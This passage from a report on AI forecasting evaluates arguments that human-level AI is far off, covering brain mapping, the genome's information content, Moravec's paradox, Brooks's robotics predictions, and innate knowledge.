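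*How Organisms Know the World* (2022), by Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, went further. Living things notice affordances, the opportunities for action in their surroundings, and nobody can list these in advance. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. The paper argued that an algorithm works only within possibilities somebody has already defined, so general intelligence is out of reach for AI of the present kind. This is close to Dreyfus's point about the horses and has the same weakness. Language models readily suggest uses for an object that no programmer entered. They learned from people who had noticed such uses, but they also combine what they learned in new ways. The paper makes a better case that organisms have goals of their own because they must keep themselves alive, but an AI system can be extremely capable without such goals.

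The complexity claim remains popular. The narrator of a short story by the physicist Tom Murphy, in *The Big Question*, describes brains and bodies as machines "far too complex for us to comprehend or design". Although the characters admit that they don't understand thinking, they build a superhuman AI by letting the machine design much of itself.

### How hard brains are to reverse-engineer

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or, in many cases, whether it excites or inhibits. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals often differed from what the map predicted, partly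 because neurons also communicate through chemicals that travel beyond the synapses.

Larger maps have come much faster in recent years. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a simple simulation in which every neuron followed the same basic rule. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation correctly predicted neurons involved in feeding. The result was impressive for such a crude model, but the model covers a few reflexes and leaves out how a fly learns.

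The mapping of mammal brains is much further from complete. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times as large. A 2024 map of a similar piece of human cortex produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and at that rate a whole human brain would take well over a million petabytes.

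A simulation can cover more of a brain than researchers have mapped if they fill the gaps with averages. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and Japan announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The simulation demonstrates computing capacity more than understanding, because a network with the right number of parts need not behave like a mouse. The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped found, ended in 2023 without producing one.

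Allen, Greaves and Linden were therefore right about the first claim, that more data and faster computers would not quickly make it possible to copy the brain.

### Building without understanding

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors as it ran old video games such as Donkey Kong. When transistors were disabled one by one, some turned out to be necessary for one game but not for the others. These transistors only performed basic operations that the game happened to need, so calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. The methods did not reveal how the chip processes information, although engineers had designed it and understood it completely. So failure to reverse-engineer a device is weak evidence that it is hard to build.

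Developing language models did not require a wiring diagram of the brain or a theory of thought. Neuroscience did contribute to them. Artificial neurons go back to a simplified model of nerve cells from 1943, and studies of the cat's visual system inspired some early image-recognition networks. But Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017 because they wanted better machine translation and a network that they could train quickly on parallel hardware. Later teams made it larger and trained it to predict text, then trained it further on human judgements and on problems with checkable answers.

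The people who build these systems don't understand them well either. They can read every parameter of a trained network and repeat any calculation exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but they still struggle to explain why the network gives a particular answer. Understanding the training procedure was enough to produce systems that write complex software and help prove theorems. Allen and Greaves based their end-of-century date on the premise that building such systems requires a prior science of cognition. That premise was wrong for these abilities, though it is too early to judge the date itself.

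A defender can say that closing the remaining gaps, such as learning a new skill from very little experience, will require knowledge of the brain. That is possible, but sceptics were wrong when they said the same about translation and pattern recognition. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argued more narrowly that very human-like thought would require very human-like tissue, because the material affects which kinds of thinking run well in real time. He expected silicon to produce useful minds unlike ours, just as aeroplanes fly in a way no animal does. If he is right, useful AI could arrive soon even though copying a person may take a very long time.

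### The genome as an upper limit

Kurzweil answered the complexity argument by saying that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the instructions for it are short. He estimated that removing repetition would reduce the genome from 750 megabytes to about 50, and that half of that was for the brain. He compared the remaining 25 megabytes to a million lines of computer code.

A rough calculation confirms Eric Baum's point that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list giving the target of every synapse would need

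10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 450 terabytes

This is about 600,000 times the size of the genome. Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* has roughly 10¹⁵ synapses, which would make the gap ten times wider. Most of the detail must therefore come from outside the genes. An adult brain contains at most

genome + egg and womb + experience + chance

and Kurzweil's figure limits only the first term.

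The biologist PZ Myers attacked the estimate in a 2010 blog post, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He denied that the genome is a program for a brain. Genes specify proteins and help to control when cells make them, but the brain emerges from billions of cells that respond to one another as they divide, move and connect. In an embryo, physics and chemistry determine how the proteins fold and interact. The genome doesn't contain this information, so a scientist trying to derive the brain from the genome would have to calculate it.

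Myers was right that the length of the instructions doesn't measure how complex the result is or how hard it is to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, but nobody can learn good play just by reading them. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome and had meant only to set an upper limit on the amount of design information. This is a reasonable use of the genome's size, and it matters more for AI than for neuroscience, because engineers need only a good learning procedure and don't have to decode the genome to get one.

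Kurzweil also predicted in 2010 that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles of operation by 2030. Given the state of brain mapping, that looks unlikely. He was too optimistic about neuroscience, and Myers was right to criticize him for it.

### Birds and planes

Howard Campaigne, who worked at the US National Security Agency, compared AI with flight in the early 1960s. He wrote in *Time Is* that the components of the aeroplane came from people who cared more about what engines could do than about imitating birds. By his time, the question of how closely a man could imitate a bird was "dormant".

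In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo developed this into an argument about evidence. Evolution tends to make things complex, mysterious and efficient, even where a simple and wasteful design would do almost as well for human purposes. Suppose that a plain neural network ten times the size of a brain were all that human-level AI required. The brain would still look the way it does, because natural selection would have kept refining it to save energy and space. So

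P(intricate brain | AI is easy) ≈ P(intricate brain | AI is hard)

and seeing an intricate brain should hardly change anyone's estimate of how hard AI is.

Kokotajlo guessed that the crucial variable for flight was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, then had the data collected. Engines matched the ratio of bird muscle at about the time the Wright brothers flew. Before that, a sceptic could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, such as how they soar and steer, but most of these gaps in knowledge hardly delayed the aeroplane. Kokotajlo inferred that the decade of the aeroplane's invention depended on engine progress, and that insight determined who invented it. He suggested that network size and training time might be the equivalent variables for AI.

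The best objection is that extra power doesn't make up for missing knowledge in every field. Someone with a factory that could place every atom precisely would still not know how to design a tiny robot that copies itself. That example supports the opposite conclusion from flight, and Kokotajlo himself called a single historical case weak evidence. The Wrights also spent a lot of time studying birds and used simple models of lift to design their wings, according to the post *brains planes blimps and algorithms*.

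This objection weakens the forecast based on engine power, but not the point about evidence. AI's own record over the past few years answers much of the question of whether computing power can replace insight, because larger networks with more training gained abilities that nobody had designed into them. Kokotajlo also explained that to make a better argument, a pessimist would have to name a particular feature of the brain, show that human-level AI can't do without it, and explain why engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power. Most versions of the complexity argument since the 1960s include only the first of these steps.

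## The argument that old skills such as seeing and walking are hardest

According to the old-skills argument, engineers should have trouble with seeing, moving and grasping because natural selection has been refining these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to refine it. The argument depends on the premise that the longer evolution has refined a skill, the harder it is to engineer. If so, machines should master chess and mathematics early and housework very late.

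One prediction of the argument is that machines will become good at reasoning before they become good at seeing and moving. Another is that no machine will reason as well as people until it can perceive and act in the physical world. This report defines human-level AI in terms of cognitive tasks, so slow progress in robotics is a reason to expect it late only if reasoning depends on having a body. Otherwise, slow progress in robotics mainly delays the automation of physical work.

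### Moravec and Brooks

Hans Moravec described the pattern in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), while he was working on computer vision at Stanford. A program from MIT already did algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in those fields, but progress had been most disappointing in seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning, which people do without effort.

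Moravec's explanation at the time was that computers were too slow. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye, so he treated what it sees as a picture of a million pixels. He estimated that the brain applies about 1,000 simple operations to each picture, such as finding edges, and processes ten pictures a second. That makes 10,000 operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one. Matching human vision would therefore take

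10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

PDP-10s, which Moravec cut to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

Hans Moravec gave the evolutionary explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain a billion years of experience of the world. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed that it works only because much older skills support it. It was fairly easy to get computers to adult level at draughts or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

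Moravec was nevertheless optimistic about AI. He took the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, birds and mammals as a sign that it is easier to construct than people assume, and in 1976 he thought the gap in computing power could close within ten years. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), he argued that roving vehicles were on the direct path to human equivalence, because nearly all intelligent animals are large and mobile. By 1991 he was comparing the best robots to simple invertebrates, and in *The Universal Robot* (1991) he expected another decade's growth in computing to make reptile-like senses and movement possible.

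A note in John McCarthy's computer files, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), disputes Moravec's emphasis on speed. The writer, presumably McCarthy, saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power. Moravec was closer to the truth about vision. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that the main scientific ideas behind deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, existed before *Mind Children* was published. Computer vision improved dramatically only around 2012, when researchers applied those ideas using graphics chips.

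Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, drew a different lesson from the same evolutionary history. From 1986 he argued that AI should begin with simple but complete robots, about as capable as insects. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks 1990) supported this with a timeline. The last column below is calculated from his dates, some of which biologists would now change.

| Event | Years ago | Share of life's history still to come |
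| --- | --- | --- |
| First single cells | 3.5 billion | 100% |
| First fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 16% |
| First mammals | 250 million | 7% |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 0.5% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 0.07% |
| Writing | Less than 5,000 | 0.0001% |

Brooks inferred that language, expertise and reasoning come fairly easily to anything that already has what he called "the essence of being and reacting", meaning the ability to move around a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. He reasoned that this ability must be the hard part because it took most of evolution's time to develop.

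The timeline is weaker evidence than it looks. About 84% of it had passed before vertebrates appeared, and for most of that time life had no eyes or legs. If elapsed time measured difficulty, the hardest part of building a mind would be the chemistry of a single cell, which robots don't need. Some of the delay may also have been unrelated to difficulty, if Mills and colleagues are right that animals had to wait for oxygen.

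Brooks himself mentioned that evolution may have sped up because symbols had emerged. If so, AI researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He rejected this reading because robots that planned with symbols performed worse than robots that linked sensing closely to movement. But that comparison was about getting around a room, so it couldn't show whether a machine that never moved would be able to reason.

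His alternative was the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system has to extract all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. His robot Allen had three layers of control. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, with nearer obstacles pushing harder, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. The second made the robot wander by choosing a random direction about every ten seconds, and the third made it head for distant places. The robot kept avoiding obstacles because the upper layers added to the lowest one instead of replacing it.

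This approach worked well for simple robots. A company Brooks co-founded has since put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. But nobody has built a machine that can use language or do mathematics by adding layers to an insect-like robot.

### What machines mastered first

The table lists some of the main milestones and labels each skill "old" if people share it with many other animals or "new" if only people have it.

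| Year | Milestone | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion | New |
| 2015 | Neural networks made fewer errors than a trained person at naming objects in a standard set of photographs | Old |
| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading Go player | New |
| 2020 | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix | Mostly old |
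| 2022–2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 held fluent conversations on almost any subject | New |
| 2025 | AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad | New |
| 2026 | AI settled several famous mathematical problems | New |
| Not yet | Robots that can tidy any home, or hands as dexterous as a person's | Old |

Chess came early and housework is still to come, as the argument implies, but the milestones in the middle of the table don't follow the order it predicts. Machines learned to recognise objects before they mastered Go or fluent language, and they drove passengers around a city several years before they could do research-level mathematics. Naming the objects in a photograph is only a small part of seeing, but it is one of the things Moravec and his contemporaries found difficult.

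The mathematical results are the best support for the order prediction. Besides helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, AI settled three other well-known problems within two weeks in November and December 2026:

- Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a relative of the famous P versus NP problem, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. It establishes that the additions and multiplications needed grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.
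- An Anthropic model solved the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The problem asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. The model built one that doesn't.
- An OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

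No robot can yet do a child's share of the housework, so this is a striking gap in the direction Moravec described. But he also thought abstract reasoning was not intrinsically difficult, and it took another 38 years to get from *Mind Children* to these proofs. Narayanan's explanation is that Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks when somebody had specified every rule. Reasoning was easy for machines only in small, closed worlds like this, and such programs broke down on real problems, which take a great deal of common-sense knowledge.

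The order prediction therefore deserves partial credit. It was right about hands and homes, and wrong about recognising what is in a picture.

### Robots at home and cars on the road

Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, has proposed 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, all of which an eight-year-old could do. They include hanging up a shirt that has a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. The robotics company Physical Intelligence tried some of them, including using a key and washing a greasy pan, with robot arms and simple grippers. After training on examples of each task, its robots succeeded in about half of their attempts, according to *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025).

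Robots do worse on longer jobs. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested programs on 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, where a robot had to find its way around, pick things up and do many steps in the right order. The winning entry, by Larchenko and colleagues, scored 26% even with credit for partly finished tasks, while people almost always complete such jobs.

AI has done much better at driving. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, and Waymo's analysis found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported these figures, and a total of more than half a million rides a week, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

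The same article reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had already taken its cars off freeways in May after earlier safety incidents.

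Waymo's cars also get human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but many cars stopped to request confirmation from remote staff. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that so many requests arrived at once that waiting cars blocked busy junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door a passenger has left open.

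These failures don't fit the old-skills argument very well. A car that drives into a construction closure has probably detected the cones but misjudged what they mean, or what the police officers ahead want it to do, and no animal evolved to deal with either. Waymo's difficulties seem to come mostly from unusual situations. Seeing and steering, which should have been hardest according to the argument, work well enough to make the cars safer than human drivers.

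### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. His latest review is *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A robot takes a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 (laboratory), 2028 (in use) | No plausible demonstration, according to Brooks |
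| A robot finds its way around almost any US home | 2026 (laboratory), 2030 (expensive product) | No demonstration, according to Brooks |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | Brooks has already marked this as correct |
| Driverless taxis operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Brooks has already marked this as correct |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 | Open |
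| A driverless taxi service picks people up anywhere, even within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo does almost exactly this, with remote human help |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Open |

His predictions about household robots have held up very well, and he admits that if anything they were too optimistic. They are also much more useful than an undated warning that robotics is hard. But "no earlier than" predictions favor pessimists, because they fail only if something arrives early. Someone who had predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every robot on the list would have an equally good record so far.

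Brooks's prediction that a driverless taxi service would arrive no earlier than 2032 looks wrong. He leaves it open because people had originally promised cars that would manage without remote staff. However, he relaxed that condition when he judged his 50-city prediction, and counted services like Waymo's as driverless. By the same standard, driverless taxi services already existed in several cities by 2025.

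Brooks was better at predicting that AI would change than how. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. He now counts large language models as that next big thing, but says he had no idea at the time that it would be them.

He has since predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Others expect much faster progress. According to Scientific American, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told journalists in March 2025 that useful humanoid robots were a few years away, fewer than five.

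Brooks explains his pessimism in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). The companies Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoid robots mostly on video of people using their hands, but video doesn't capture touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and muscles and tendons also sense force. In a Swedish experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long.

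Brooks also argues that earlier successes of machine learning relied on decades of work on recording and transmitting the right signals. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech, cameras had turned scenes into grids of pixels, and writing had turned language into strings of symbols. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording touch and playing it back. He also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing by training them to go directly from what they sense now to what they do next, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

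The case is strong, but it doesn't show that robots need human-like touch for most jobs. They may take over a lot of physical work without ever having good hands. The woman with numb fingertips did eventually light the match, and suction grippers have become much better at picking packages out of jumbled piles, partly because packaging companies chose materials that suit the grippers.

In 1990 Brooks based his argument on how long evolution had spent on sensing and movement, but in 2025 he based it mainly on missing sensors and data, which engineers could in principle supply.

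### Reasoning without a body

The dependence prediction has fared much worse than the order prediction. Language models learn mainly from text, and newer ones also learn from images. Without ever handling objects or walking, they write complex software and have answered questions about the shape of four-dimensional spaces.

Brooks acknowledges how surprising this was. Researchers had long expected that a machine would need experience of the physical world before its words could mean anything, and he describes language models as self-contained language machines without that experience. He still complains that they make things up, but that concerns their reliability, while his 1990 hypothesis was about whether such a system could be intelligent at all.

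Language models probably get their grounding from the people who wrote their training text. Those people had bodies, so a sentence about a heavy box contains something its author learned by lifting one. This doesn't work as a defence of the forecast, because engineers already have the text. Brooks had required that a system get all its knowledge through its own sensors.

Narayanan defends the argument differently. He suspects that abstract reasoning is not a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities underneath. In January 2026 he wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law and science was still very much unsolved. In mathematics, the proofs later that year are hard to reconcile with this view. But mathematicians can check a proof, while nobody can quickly check whether a legal strategy or a research programme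 is wise. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these two kinds of task. If they are right, machines may struggle with open-ended work because they lack feedback, which a body would not necessarily provide.

In robotics, language models have instead helped machines act in the physical world. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn and colleagues at Google connected a language model to a robot in a mock office kitchen. If someone told the robot that they had spilled a drink, for example, the language model scored possible actions by how useful they would be, and another program estimated which of them the robot could manage from where it stood. The system chose a correct sequence of actions 84% of the time, and the robot carried out the whole sequence 74% of the time.

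A year later, Brohan and colleagues trained a single network, RT-2, on text and images from the web as well as recordings of robots. It succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web training. These robots got much of their common sense from text and pictures, whereas Moravec and Brooks expected machines to build it on top of sensing and movement.

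Some cognitive tasks, perhaps in engineering or medicine, may need physical experience. But machines without bodies have learned to write software and do mathematics, which are among the clearest examples of abstract thought. Slow progress in robotics is therefore poor evidence that human-level AI is far away.

### Evolutionary age or training data

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil 2024) gives the best modern version of the old-skills argument. Erdil assumes that performance depends on computing, data and algorithms. He estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over the first 30 years of life. Leading AI systems already use at least as much computing and far more data. He concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks that people still do better.

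Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be greatest in old skills where improvement made a large difference to survival or reproduction. Basic communication is old too, but he thinks selection on it was weak until human culture took off, because communicating well is little use to an animal surrounded by others that communicate badly. He thinks AI will automate a task earlier if evolution did little to optimise it and if engineers can supply far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime.

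From this he predicted that software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, and arts such as writing and composing would be automated relatively early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. So far this looks right, especially for software and mathematics, although two years is a short test and by the end of 2024 many people expected the same.

Erdil proposes a rough way to tell how strongly evolution has optimised a skill. If nearly everyone is about equally good at it after the same amount of practice, selection has probably worked on it for a long time. If the best people are far ahead of the typical person, as in mathematical research, it probably hasn't. This helps explain why the paradox seems strange, since people tend to call a task easy when everyone can do it. By Erdil's test, evolution has probably also optimised face recognition, which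 nearly everyone is very good at and which matters a great deal to social animals. But in 2014, Facebook's DeepFace was almost as accurate as people at judging whether two photographs showed the same person (97.35% compared with 97.53%).

A discussion with Erdil on Epoch AI's podcast extended the paradox to agency and common sense, which have remained difficult even as AI has become better at reasoning. That difficulty has shrunk quickly in software, probably because AI agents can practise on enormous numbers of problems and run tests to see whether they have succeeded. A robot learning plumbing has no comparable way to practise and check its work.

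The simplest rival explanation is that machines first master the tasks for which engineers have plenty of data or can generate it. Language models learned from trillions of words and vision systems from millions of labelled photographs, while AlphaZero generated its own data by playing chess against itself. Robotics researchers, by contrast, often record a person guiding a robot through the same 10- to 30-second action hundreds of times, and even 500 recordings of 30 seconds amount to only about four hours. The data explanation is close to Michie's view that people owe their mastery of everyday skills to practice.

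Narayanan's more basic objection is that nobody has properly tested the paradox. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find these uninteresting and mostly talk about the tasks on which people and machines differ, so human and machine difficulty seem to be opposites. The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* argues similarly that the two are poorly aligned rather than opposite. These arguments are a good reason not to treat the paradox as a general law, but they don't explain why robots are so clumsy.

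Explanations based on a skill's evolutionary age and on the available training data often lead to the same predictions. Both imply that language models would learn to program before robots learned to use their hands, so that result doesn't favor either explanation. Testing them against each other requires tasks for which their predictions differ.

| Task | If age decides | If data decides | Result so far |
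| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising faces and objects | Late | Early | Early |
| Walking over rough ground | Late | Early, because robots can practise in simulation | Good in four-legged robots, much less so in humanoids |
| Running a large organisation for years | Early | Late | AI can't yet do this reliably |

Walking is an especially useful case because it is very old and has little to do with language or written knowledge. In 2022, Miki and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulation and sent it on an hour-long hike in the Alps, which it finished in the time recommended for people. Simulators reproduce hard ground fairly well but are much worse at wet cloth, soft fruit or peanut butter. That would explain why robots have improved faster at walking than at using their hands, though both skills are old.

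On this evidence, data explains the order better than evolutionary age does. Age may still matter when the amount of data is similar, as Erdil's version implies. Researchers could check this by measuring how many examples a machine needs to match people on each of many different tasks. If machines consistently need more examples for older skills, evolution has probably given people better algorithms for those skills.

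Touch could provide a more direct test. Suppose a company equips thousands of robot hands with good touch sensors and collects millions of hours of recordings. If the hands improve as quickly as image recognition did after 2012, the main obstacle was a lack of data. If they stay clumsy, the brain's control of the hand probably contains something that engineers haven't found.

Robot hands complicate this test, because evolution produced skin, muscles and tendons as well as skills. Brooks notes that nobody has made jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. Engineers can separate hardware problems from software problems by having a skilled person operate the robot remotely. If the person is clumsy too, the robot needs a better body or better feedback to its operator. The fault lies in the program or its training if the person does the job well and the program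 can't. Humanoid companies tend to use remote operators in live demonstrations of handling objects, which suggests that their programs still limit the robots more than the hands do.

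## The argument that infants inherit knowledge machines must learn

Animals manage with very little data, even though a shortage of it may be what keeps robots clumsy. A foal walks within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt without having seen it done. Children take longer, but they learn a language from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model. According to the inherited-knowledge argument, this is possible because most of the learning happened during evolution. Young animals are born with expectations about the world and only have to fill in the details. On this view, a machine that starts without such expectations must repeat that process or acquire the same structure in some other way.

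This argument implies that human-level AI is far away only if machines have no quick way to acquire the knowledge that infants inherit. The usual evidence for that premise is machines' poor sample efficiency, meaning that they learn much less than people do from the same amount of experience.

### Building structure in

The psychologist Gary Marcus set out the argument as an equation. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treated thinking as a function of four things:

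cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing the world, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a truly blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be very close to zero. Animals are far from blank slates. Even when nerve cells cannot signal to one another, which prevents experience from shaping the brain, the brain still has its normal basic structure at birth.

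Marcus listed ten things that AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to weigh drawbacks against benefits. He later thought he should have added time. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, debated him in October 2017 and argued that none of the ten had to be innate.

Marcus pointed out how much programmers had built into DeepMind's game-playing programs, which had seemed to support LeCun because the company described one of them as starting "tabula rasa". The programmers supplied the rules, the layout of the board and a method for searching through possible moves. They also used convolutional layers, which recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board. Marcus warned that a system with nothing built in might have to repeat much of evolution, but he gave no date. He admitted that nobody had systematically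 tested which kinds of innate knowledge help.

Later work showed that engineers could remove more of this structure than Marcus expected. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and Go without a copy of the rules to plan with, although it kept the built-in search. In 2020, Google researchers replaced convolution in image recognition with a more general design. The new design did worse than convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million photographs but better after training on 300 million, so the built-in structure helped mainly when data were scarce.

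Marcus was right that no working system starts completely blank. But language models now reason about objects, causes and time, although nobody built those concepts into them. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that human-level AI would not arrive by the end of 2029, a deadline that has not yet passed.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) made a similar case using the video game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A DeepMind program played for 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as a human player had practised, and its first version still scored less than a tenth as much. Lake and colleagues thought people do better because they already understand how objects move and what other agents want, and can combine familiar ideas in new ways. As Marcus noted, Lake and colleagues avoided taking a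 position on whether this knowledge is innate.

The gap in Atari games has narrowed since then. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero slightly outscored people on the median game of 26 after only two hours of play, though it still did badly at Frostbite. It planned using a model of each game, much as Lake and colleagues had recommended, but it had to learn that model from scratch.

### Squeezing a brain through a genome

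The neuroscientist Anthony Zador put more weight on inheritance than Marcus did. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argued that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning. For example, some species of deer mice dig long, complex burrows and others dig simple ones, and pups reared by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

He explained this with two imaginary species that end up equally capable. One performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. More members of the first species survive that month, and they can breed sooner. Learning is an advantage only if it leads to better adult performance, for example because the environment changes too quickly for genes to adapt.

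Since the genome is far too small to list a large brain's connections, it has to contain compact rules for wiring one. Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suggested that it might be useful, because rules short enough to fit in the genome have to be general and so may suit problems that no ancestor faced. This is close to Eric Baum's idea of the genome as a compact program, but Zador wanted engineers to look for such wiring rules.

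Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with two artificial neural networks. A large network did the task, and a small one, the "genome", specified the large one's connections. Each neuron in the large network had a short binary label, and the small network calculated the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels.

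The experiment alternated between learning and inheritance. The researchers trained the large network briefly, then trained the small one to reproduce its connections. They used the small network to build a new large one and repeated the process, 500 times for handwritten digits. The table shows how well the large network recognised images before any further training. A network with random connections would score about 10%.

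| Task | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score of an ordinary trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill after it was compressed about 3,500-fold. A very short set of instructions can therefore encode a lot of skill, which makes it easier to see how a genome could produce a spider that hunts.

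But the inherited connections did not make the networks learn faster. On the photographs, they started at a higher score and improved at the same rate as a blank network that had reached that score. A network with connections inherited from the digit task learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a blank one. Transfer from the photographs to pictures of house numbers worked much better. The compressed connections helped as much as a full copy, with 1/92 as many values.

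These results support Zador's account of newborn skills better than his hope for rapid learning. A child who learns chess is not using a chess program that was present at birth, so the pessimist's argument holds only if inheritance speeds up the learning of new things. The experiment also used gradient descent for both stages. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, because what each large network learned went straight into the next genome. Still, the experiment shows that engineers can create a compact inheritance without natural selection.

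Zador gave no date for human-level AI, but he suggested that AI would match animals before it matched people. He thought that AI in 2019 was far from matching a mouse or even a spider, and that the step from mouse to human might be small. Instead, language models learned to write software and prove theorems before any robot could live like a mouse. He also argued that only a machine structured much like a brain could match people's abilities, which was wrong at least for writing software and proving theorems.

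### Ghosts, squirrels and driving lessons

By 2025, the argument had moved from whether machines could reason to whether they could learn as people do. Several well-known researchers discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

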